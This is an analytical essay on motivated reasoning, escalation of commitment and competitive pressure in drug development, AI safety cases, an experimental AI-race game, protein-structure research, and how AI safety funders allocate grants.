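The third manager's problem is *escalation of commitment*, putting more into a failing project because one has already invested in it. In the psychologist Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students invested an imaginary company's research and development money and then learned that the division they had chosen was doing badly. They gave it more money in the next round than did students who were told that someone else had made the first choice. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people whether an airline should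 finish developing a plane after a rival had brought out a better one. People were much more willing to spend the last tenth of the budget if the company had already spent the rest.

*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates two situations in which past spending affects people's decisions. In one, someone who has paid for a theatre ticket goes to the play even though he would now prefer dinner with a friend. In the other, someone has to decide whether to continue an unfinished project, such as the supersonic airliner Concorde. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* questions the usual assumption that the imaginary scenarios in this research all measure the same thing, so a person who sits through a bad play to get his money's worth may still be willing to cancel a failing project.

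Unfinished projects are also harder to judge from outside, because a large total loss doesn't prove that anyone kept spending when they should have stopped. If a project has cost $90 million, needs another $10 million and will then be worth $15 million, the company should finish it. It will lose $85 million overall, but it would lose $90 million by stopping. Finishing would be a mistake only if the result were worth less than $10 million.

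Persistence sometimes succeeds by luck, too. *Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) describes how an entrepreneur and BP drilled in the Libyan desert for seven years without success. After the order to stop, the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet and found one of the world's largest oil fields. People rarely tell stories about wells that stayed dry, so this one doesn't show how often persistence succeeds.

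Motivated reasoning can cause escalation. Staw's students may have expected the division to recover because they wanted to believe that their first choice was right. But a manager can also escalate without any false beliefs, for example because cancelling would make her look wasteful. A second opinion on the evidence would help with motivated reasoning. If the manager is protecting her reputation, it would be better to let somebody else decide whether to continue.

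### Why failing drugs are hard to stop

Only about 10% of the drugs that companies test in human trials win approval, and failures account for about 75% of development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Companies could save a lot of money by stopping failures sooner. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004), a Novartis vice-president says that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". At the magazine's figure of $30,000 a day for a drug in trials, an extra year costs about $11 million per drug, though the estimate of a year is one executive's impression.

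Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, argue that the main obstacles are human. They say companies could design better early tests, but scientists are too optimistic and don't want to abandon what they have invested in, and companies reward them for moving projects forward. *Progression-seeking bias and rational optimism in research and development* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) uses the term *progression-seeking bias*, and *Schrödinger’s Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020) defines progression bias as a reluctance to terminate failing projects quickly. These are short articles by overlapping groups of people, and they mostly offer argument and experience.

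Dennis Lendrem describes a example of this in *Accepting R&D Failure*, published in The Medicine Maker. In 1990 he attended a meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a new drug in humans. The data didn't look great, and he wanted another toxicity study. Others wanted to apply at once, partly because the study would cause delay and "might even yield further negative data". The company also had an annual quota of applications.

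The problem here may have been the incentive, even though this looks like a perfect case of motivated reasoning. Kunda's chemist doesn't realise that she is avoiding bad news, whereas the people at this meeting gave it as a reason. They seem to have understood the risk quite well and preferred to meet their quota. Lendrem doesn't say how the drug turned out.

The same difficulty affects the argument about start-ups. McMeekin and colleagues think small companies are even worse at stopping projects, because many have only one drug and their owners hope to sell the company. But it's rational for such an owner to play down the risks to a buyer, and the owner may privately have a very accurate idea of the drug's chances.

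Late failures can also become more expensive even when managers are unbiased and accept every bad result immediately. Lendrem says drug companies halved the development time of successful drugs between 1990 and 2010, largely by running studies at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose a safety study costs $10 million, an effectiveness trial costs $50 million, and 70% of drugs fail the safety study. If the company waits for the safety result, it spends $25 million per drug on average, because only 30% go on to the trial. If it runs both at once, it spends $60 million on every drug, so a budget of $600 million covers ten drugs instead of 24.

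### What the trial records show

Trial records are better evidence than recollections, though they don't reveal what anyone was thinking. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* reviews the decisions to move Alzheimer's drugs into Phase 3, the large and expensive final trials. Among these drugs were the BACE inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The third BACE inhibitor entered Phase 3 after the first two had failed to show a benefit, and the fourth entered after the third had failed. The article attributes these decisions to organisational pressure and incentives that favoured continuing.

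This explanation for the sequence of trials is an interpretation. Each new drug could have differed from the last in ways that gave its developers honest hope. The potential earnings could also justify a trial that is likely to fail. If a final trial costs $500 million and a successful drug would earn $20 billion, a 3% chance of success is enough. Earlier failures could therefore cut a drug's chances from 10% to 3% and still leave the trial a reasonable bet for the company, though perhaps not for the patients in it.

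*Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug* reviewed trials of sorafenib, which works against some cancers. Researchers kept trying it against lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma, a type of brain tumour, long after the results had become discouraging. The review calls this a reluctance to abandon hypotheses, but also offers the more sympathetic explanation that doctors badly wanted new treatments for these patients. Companies often don't explain why they stop a project, and OHE, a health economics research group, says the reasons are often a matter of conjecture.

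### What drug companies changed

Peck and colleagues propose a seven-step plan for "quick-kill" strategies, in which companies test a drug's weak points early and stop if it fails. They want companies to reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, and to drop targets for how many projects move forward or at least tie them to quality. They also want companies to work out what else they could have done with the money, and to tell staff how their early decisions turned out. The first two changes address incentives, while the last two could help with honest mistakes and perhaps with bias.

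Some companies have made changes of this kind. Novartis gave a "courage award" for stopping hopeless projects in time. Its *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* tells teams to report facts to their managers and resist the urge to "sell" the project. One example is an inhaled drug that a team dropped after it inflamed the lungs in early tests. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether Novartis now stops projects sooner than before.

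*Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success* reports that GSK goes further and expects an explicit numerical estimate of this probability whenever it reviews a drug at an early stage. Colleagues can then see which assumptions the estimate depends on. A hopeful scientist can still choose optimistic assumptions, and the article leaves open how well the estimates predict success.

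Another approach is to set the conditions for continuing before the results come in. *How are progression decisions made following external randomised pilot trials?* interviewed people who had run small trials to find out whether a full one was worthwhile. They had set such conditions, but they also considered their enthusiasm for the research and whether the team could stay together. For many, the real barrier was getting the next trial funded. Conditions set in advance do little to constrain a decision if people treat them as one consideration among several.

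Stopping projects early can also mean losing good ones. In *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a Chinese commentary posted by ipsvirus (2015), the commentator objects that the plan would have ended some of the most successful drugs in history. The first statin failed in its first animal model, and Prozac failed its first Phase 2 trial. He adds that good and bad projects are hard to tell apart, and says a company that picks winners 5% of the time will go out of business, while one that manages 10% will become a giant.

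The objection is a good one, but its strength depends on how accurate the early tests are. Suppose a company has 100 drugs, ten of which work, and a final trial costs $100 million per drug. Testing them all costs $10 billion, or $1 billion per success. Suppose an early test costs $5 million per drug and rejects 60% of the bad drugs, but also 20% of the good ones. Eight good drugs and 36 bad ones go on to final trials. The total falls to $4.9 billion, or about $610 million per success, and the company can spend the savings on other drugs. If the test rejects only 20% of the bad drugs, each success costs about $1.06 billion and the company would be better off without it. A list of famous drugs that were nearly abandoned shows that early tests make mistakes, but not whether the industry's tests are accurate enough to lower the cost per success.

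### When honest people disagree

Someone who dismisses evidence against her own project may have had good reason to believe in the project. Suppose two scientists are waiting for the result of a drug safety test. Both think there is an 80% chance that the test is sound and always gives the right answer, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and no better than a coin toss. The optimist is 90% sure that the drug is safe, and the pessimist is 90% sure that it isn't. The test then indicates that the drug is dangerous.

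| | Chance the drug is safe: before | After | Chance the test is faulty: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 90% | 50% | 20% | 56% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 1% | 20% | 12% |

For the optimist, the chance of this result was 18%. A sound test of a dangerous drug accounts for 8 percentage points (80% of 10%), and a faulty test accounts for the other 10 (half of 20%). So she should now think there is a 10 ÷ 18, or 56%, chance that the test is faulty. Both she and the pessimist have followed the rules of probability exactly, even though she looks to him like someone making excuses. If the result had been "safe", the pessimist would have doubted the test instead.

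In a 2019 paper on research into climate change opinions, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that people who reject a finding may be trying to get the right answer but disagree about which evidence is credible. Some famous experiments are open to the same explanation. In 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view, as honest people with different starting beliefs might.

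Researchers can get round this by assigning the motive at random, as long as the assignment itself isn't evidence about the question people are judging. In the trivia game, chance decided who would play with the man and who would play against him, so the two groups had the same beliefs about him on average, and students could learn nothing about his knowledge from being his opponent. In other experiments, researchers told some students that they had a (fictitious) enzyme deficiency, and those students rated the test as less accurate than students who were told they were fine. But young people who feel healthy have some reason to doubt a test that finds them ill, so the lower ratings may reflect reasonable doubt rather than motive.

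A weaker design uses a comparison group with similar beliefs but no stake. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the danger as minor. This evidence is fairly persuasive if men and women started with the same beliefs about caffeine.

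None of the evidence from drug companies meets either standard. A company could produce evidence that does by randomly assigning new scientists to one of two projects. Before starting work, all of them would read both projects' files and estimate each project's chance of success. If each group favoured its own project, different starting beliefs would be an unlikely explanation.

### Arguing that one's own AI is safe

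AI developers face a similar conflict when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become more prominent in leading developers' safety policies. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that "constructing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning". They worry that the developer aims to demonstrate that the system is safe when it should be finding out whether it is. For instance, a team might test a model's hacking ability on substitute tasks that are less likely to bring it out.

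Small errors of this kind could matter a lot, because a safety case needs many claims to be true at once. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the evidence supports only 97% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole should be 81%. A team that slightly overrated each component, at 99.3%, would report a 5% chance of being wrong instead of 19%.

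Barrett and colleagues make an argument about what developers are likely to do, but they didn't observe any doing it. They tried to quantify various doubts by having 50 copies of a small language model play experts and estimate probabilities. The estimate for the doubt that evaluators might bias their tasks under pressure was 66%. But seven of the eight doubts got between 62% and 73%, so the model may just have rated nearly everything as probable.

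Their remedy is to have people inside the company who didn't help write the safety case look for flaws in it, and then have outsiders do the same. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. This works only if the two sides are evenly matched. A critic who sees a redacted summary can't do much against a team that has the model and all the test results, and two sides that share a mistaken assumption won't question it. Still, an explicit argument gives critics something specific to challenge, and Kunda's experiments suggest that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

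People who warn about AI can have a preferred conclusion, just as developers can. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years may have friends, a reputation and a salary that depend on the danger being real, and she may be proud of having seen it coming. Evidence about future AI systems is thin, so optimists and pessimists both have plenty of room to interpret it as they like. Slight preferences could also compound. If someone finds 10% more evidence for her side than against it, gives it 10% more weight and remembers 10% more of it, balanced evidence will seem to favour her by about 1.33 to 1. Kahan points out in Discover that noticing this only in one's opponents would itself be motivated reasoning.

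### Irresponsible companies with responsible employees

A company can take terrible risks even if nobody there reasons badly. Suppose it has to choose between a cautious plan with a 2% chance of bankruptcy and a reckless plan with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company along with everybody else. If the company considers only its finances, the reckless plan is better, because either outcome would wipe the company out and the catastrophe is less likely. Every employee might prefer the cautious plan. But an engineer who refuses to work on the reckless one may expect the company to replace her, and one who knows only his own part of the project may not see the danger. This argument doesn't establish how often companies behave this way.

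Hiring can also produce a company full of optimists without anyone changing their mind. If 500 engineers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another 500 put it at 2%, their average estimate is 11%. If only 50 of the first group but 250 of the second are willing to join a lab, and it hires them all, the average among its staff will be 5%. An outsider could easily conclude that working at the lab had distorted its staff's judgement.

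Similarly, if the staff of five labs all think their own lab is the most responsible, the staff of at least four must be wrong. They may have persuaded themselves after they arrived, or they may have joined the lab they already thought was best. Asking people for their estimates before they join and again a year later would help distinguish these explanations, although what they learned about AI during that year could also change their estimates.

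## Does competition lead people to choose speed over safety?

A lab whose staff judge the evidence fairly may still cut corners on safety because a rival is catching up. Mathematical models of AI races have long predicted this, but there was little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple version of the race for money.

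### A race between two imaginary companies

The players came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each played a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.

Choosing Unsafe also paid more. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

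Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose Anna and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60%, and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna earns | Ben earns | Anna's steps so far | Ben's steps so far |
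| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

Anna wins, and the prize brings her total to 108.4 units, or about £2.17. She chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so her chance of losing it all is three fifths of 60%, or 36%. On average, she would keep 69.4 units. Ben keeps his 6.6 units, about 13p, for certain.

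Ben would have done better to choose Unsafe in the last round. He would have tied with Anna and held 58 units with a 36% chance of losing them, for an average of about 37 units.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict how often she chose Unsafe.

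Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. To measure taste for risk, the researchers had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units. These picks didn't predict players' choices in the race. This is less surprising given that a player who expects to lose the race runs no risk by choosing Unsafe, so even a very cautious person might choose it.

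After seeing how the first players behaved, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. These players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than each of the other groups, and the differences were just statistically significant. But they played months later, and about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% risk group and 43% in the 90% risk group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

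### What the players seemed to respond to

After they found no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the *odds* of a choice, meaning the chance that a player makes it divided by the chance that she doesn't. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e*ᵇ, so a coefficient of 0.607 multiplies them by about 1.83. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, her odds would rise from 1 to 1.83 and her chance to 65%.

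| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 65% |
| Player is one step behind | 0.296 | 1.34 | 57% |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 | 55% |

The estimate for the opponent's choice applies when the player chose Safe in the last round, and the estimate for falling behind applies when both players chose Safe in that round.

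The opponent's choice is the best supported of these factors, since it mattered in every version of the main analysis. Falling behind has much weaker support, even though it is in the paper's title. Its p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 when first-round choices are left out. The estimate also reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. Among them, being a step behind went with about 16% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. One possible reason is that players inclined to choose Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so. The players in front would then include many who choose Unsafe anyway, which could hide a real effect of falling behind.

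Even the estimate of the opponent's influence depends on the method. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the opponent's influence multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by only 1.33 and narrowly missed statistical significance. That method may count some of the partners' real influence on each other as part of the pair's general level, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

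Exploratory findings like these need replication because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. If a researcher tests 20 factors that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A common correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The effect of the opponent's influence (p = 0.002) would remain significant after correcting for 20 tests, but the effect of falling behind would not if there were even two.

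Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on what happened earlier in the race. A new experiment could address this by pairing people with a computer that chooses Unsafe in random rounds and giving some players a random head start.

### When it pays to copy a rival

If players do copy an Unsafe opponent, they may just be playing well. The payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han derived for a race of average length let us compare a player who always chooses Safe with one who always chooses Unsafe.

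| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 60% and 90%, a player does better by choosing whichever of these two plans her rival has chosen. Two Safe players do much better than two Unsafe ones, but a player whose rival is Unsafe does worse if she alone slows down. At 60%, such a player may understand the risk perfectly and choose Unsafe because she prefers 27.2 units to 5.4. This may also help explain why the players behaved alike at 60% and 90%.

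Fernández Domingos and Han measured players' choices, not the "fear of falling behind" they write about. They also gave every player a rival, so their experiment can't show how much competition contributed to unsafe choices. The unsafe option paid more in every round, so many people might have chosen it even without a rival.

The game also differed greatly from a real AI race. The prize was £2, and the players were members of the public with an average age of 28. Each player faced one opponent and knew the exact odds of a setback, which no AI developer knows. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If it had also hurt other people, players might have taken more care, or less if they bore only part of the harm themselves.

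### Adding a competitor

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) varied whether players faced competition. Students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles and guessed whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. They could uncover one tile a second before guessing. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the record of an earlier student, and scored nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly.

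If six of the first seven tiles are yellow and every arrangement of the rest is equally likely, there is an 88% chance that most of the tiles are yellow, so guessing yellow is worth 0.76 points on average (0.88 − 0.12). If a few more tiles would raise that chance to 95%, the guess would be worth 0.90 points, and a student playing alone might well wait. But if her competitor guesses after seven tiles and is right 88% of the time, she can score only in the other 12% of cases, so her more careful guess is worth about 0.11 points.

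The students with competitors uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. Journal reviewers had approved the plan before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, so this isn't a pattern they only noticed afterwards. They also tested whether competition makes people work harder, by having some students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that it did, though the result was inconclusive.

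This is good evidence that competition can make people hurry, but not that they used poor judgement, because hurrying was the sensible response to the scoring.

### Racing to solve proteins

*Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow protein crystals, fire X-rays at them and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time at each stage tends to produce a more accurate structure. They then upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein chose this field because the archive scores the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein. The scores cover how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data left out of the fitting, and how many of the model's angles are implausible.

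Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked by predicting its structure's citations from facts that scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a race whenever a second team had uploaded a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. They measured speed by the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure.

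They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The chance of a race was about 10% for the promising proteins and 6% for the unpromising ones. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a project. They finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

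Larger proteins are harder to work with, but adjusting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. This suggests that the gap isn't mostly due to promising proteins being harder to solve. The gap also appeared among projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't only due to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

The best check uses structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about being first. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell less than other scientists' did. This difference suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation drop in quality, assuming that any hidden difficulty affects both groups equally.

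Structures that were actually in a race were hardly any worse than the rest, which is awkward for the claim that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the *threat* of a rival, and that counting the races that reached the final stage measures that threat poorly. They compared human proteins, which attract more races, with proteins from other species. If competition explains the whole difference in quality between the two groups, the extra competition for human proteins lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. Their answer is reasonable, though human proteins could differ in other ways that affect quality.

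In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results. They told some that another team was very probably working on a similar project and others that this was unlikely. Those with a probable rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. More than 8,000 researchers in a wider range of fields gave broadly similar answers. The choices were hypothetical and only a minority of researchers replied, but the answers suggest that scientists would save most of the time without dropping many checks, perhaps by putting other projects aside.

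Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. But this is evidence about careless work rather than danger, because an inaccurate protein structure doesn't hurt anyone directly.

### Do scientists exaggerate the threat?

Rushing can be a sound response to a real threat, but scientists may also overestimate the threat. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed 822 structural biologists about a finished project they were about to publish. On average, the biologists put the chance that a rival would publish first at 27%. In the archive, this happened to about 3% of projects, and to 8% of those most like the one in the survey.

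The biologists also overestimated how many citations they would lose by coming second. They expected 59% fewer than the winner, but the actual difference was 21%, or about 14% in the most similar cases. Multiplying the chance of coming second by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% by the biologists' estimates and about 1% in similar real cases.

This is the clearest sign of misjudgement in any of these studies, because it compares what people believe with what happens. It may overstate the error, though. The archive shows only rivals working on almost the same protein, and scientists may have had other kinds of overlap in mind. The real rate also comes from people who were already hurrying, and a scientist who slowed down might lose more often. The worry has some basis too, since Hill and Stein found that scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations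 for their later work. The survey question was about the last stage of a project, when most of the work is over. If scientists overestimate the threat as much at the start, they probably rush more than is in their own interest.

Falling behind doesn't always make scientists hurry, either. Teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already uploaded theirs. They also added more proteins to their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. The difference is partly because the archive publishes every structure within a year of its upload, which left the other teams little time for changes. The slower group also includes only teams that didn't give up. Still, their behaviour makes sense. Unlike the loser in the AI race experiment, who got none of the prize, the runner-up gets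 about 44% of the two papers' citations, so a better paper is worth writing even when it can't be first.

### How to tell fear from good strategy

Researchers could test whether players in the AI race experiment misjudge their opponents by asking them to predict their opponent's next move and paying them for accuracy. Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time overall. If they expected their opponents to choose it 80% of the time, they would be racing partly because they overestimated the threat.

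Researchers could test for fear by keeping the rival on the screen but making her irrelevant to the player's earnings. Anyone who passed a certain number of steps would win a prize, and pay in each round would depend only on the player's own choice. A player who still switched to Unsafe whenever the rival pulled ahead would be responding to something other than money.

The existing rules also allow a test of whether players will give up money to avoid losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a player's rival chooses Unsafe in every round. If she also chooses Unsafe every time, the two tie and she can expect 6.8 units. If she chooses Safe just once, she falls half a step behind for good. She can no longer win, so she can't suffer a setback, and she can expect 16.6 units by choosing Unsafe in all the other rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that staying behind on purpose can be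 the safer plan when the risk is this high. A player who cares only about money should therefore let the rival win. Many players might not notice this, so researchers would have to show them both figures first. Anyone who still kept up with the rival would be giving up 9.8 expected units to avoid losing.

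## How do funders of AI safety research choose projects?

Much AI safety research happens at universities and non-profits, outside the competing AI companies. A few large philanthropies provide most of its funding. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

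The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, gives estimates for the other main funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
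| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 74% of these five funders' total in 2025 and is expected to provide about 58% in 2026. The forecasts are rough, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. But if Coefficient Giving's staff had wrongly dismissed a whole line of research in 2025, the other four funders would have had only $125 million in total to make up for it.

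Governments and AI companies also fund outside research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund whose backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund has over $10 million and chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Paying through a separate fund presumably gives a company less influence over which projects are chosen. The OpenAI Foundation is a less independent source because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

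### One grantmaker and one signature

At Coefficient Giving, a grant usually starts with a staff member's own research rather than an application. That person investigates the project, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving has removed steps that caused delay. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

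Deciding quickly can be reasonable. Suppose two more months of checking would raise the chance of choosing a good project from 60% to 65%, but the delay would reduce the project's value by 10%. The funder would do slightly worse by checking, because 65% of 90% is 58.5%. If the delay reduced the value by only 5%, checking would be worthwhile. Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because its head of AI grantmaking thinks AI could transform society within a few years. If that belief is wrong, the mistake will affect many grants, and a colleague who shares the belief won't catch it when providing a second signature.

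Averaging two people's judgments can't remove much noise, particularly if the second person mostly reads the first one's case for the grant. Motivated reasoning is also an obvious risk, because Coefficient Giving's staff encourage groups they already fund to propose bigger plans and then judge those plans. They recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double their support over the previous four years. They may be right to back these groups, since they know them far better than a stranger would.

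Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts about 70 people there who work on AI safety, so $1 billion in grants would come to roughly $14 million per person. A project that none of them has heard of is considered only if it comes in through an open call. Coefficient Giving ran one for research on testing AI capabilities when it was called Open Philanthropy. Anyone could send a short expression of interest, and most grants were planned to be between $200,000 and $5 million.

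### Combining recommenders' valuations

SFF gives more people a say, without requiring them to agree. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve "recommenders" evaluated applications for Tallinn:

1. Each recommender estimated how much good another dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. The first $100,000 might pay for a crucial researcher, and the tenth for something much less useful.
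2. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their estimates.
3. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender.
4. Software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn made some final adjustments.

A project can do well in this process without a high average score. Take the three projects from the discussion of peer review: Steady (7, 7, 7), Disputed (9, 8, 3) and Unfamiliar (6, 6, 6). If each reviewer gave a third of the money to her favourite, Disputed would get two thirds of it, even though Steady has a higher average. Steady would get the other third, and Unfamiliar would still get nothing.

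Relying on enthusiasm also makes individual errors more consequential. Suppose a weak project has a 5% chance of greatly impressing any one recommender by mistake. If twelve recommenders judge it independently, it has a 46% chance of impressing at least one. Discussion may correct some of these mistakes. SFF also includes a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that uses the average of everyone's estimates, but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

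The recommenders were split into a general Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, and the tracks' recommendations differed a lot. The research group PIBBSS got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. Lightcone Infrastructure got $1,245,000 from the Main Track and $26,000 from the Freedom Track. These gaps probably exaggerate the disagreement, since another dollar does less good once one track has paid for a group's most useful work. Conflicts of interest may also explain some of the gaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute and presumably couldn't direct money to it.

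The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected the Freedom Track's three recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. Jaan Tallinn's view of whom to trust may therefore have affected the results as much as anyone's view of a particular project. If he tends to trust people who think as he does, adding more such recommenders will reduce the noise in their combined judgment but not the bias they share.

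The same round allows a small comparison of quick and slow decisions, because SFF pays some applicants early, through "Speculation Grants", before the recommenders finish. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 this way, but the final recommendation was only $85,000. Among the groups SFF went on to recommend, early payments exceeded final recommendations by a total of $0.59 million, or about 9% of the early money those groups had received. If the slower judgement was better, which nobody knows, SFF overpaid fairly little in order to act quickly. The recommenders may also have known about the early grants and adjusted their recommendations accordingly.

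### Open calls

An open call brings in people the funder has never met. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the Alignment Project's first round. Its staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in fields from learning theory to economics won funding.

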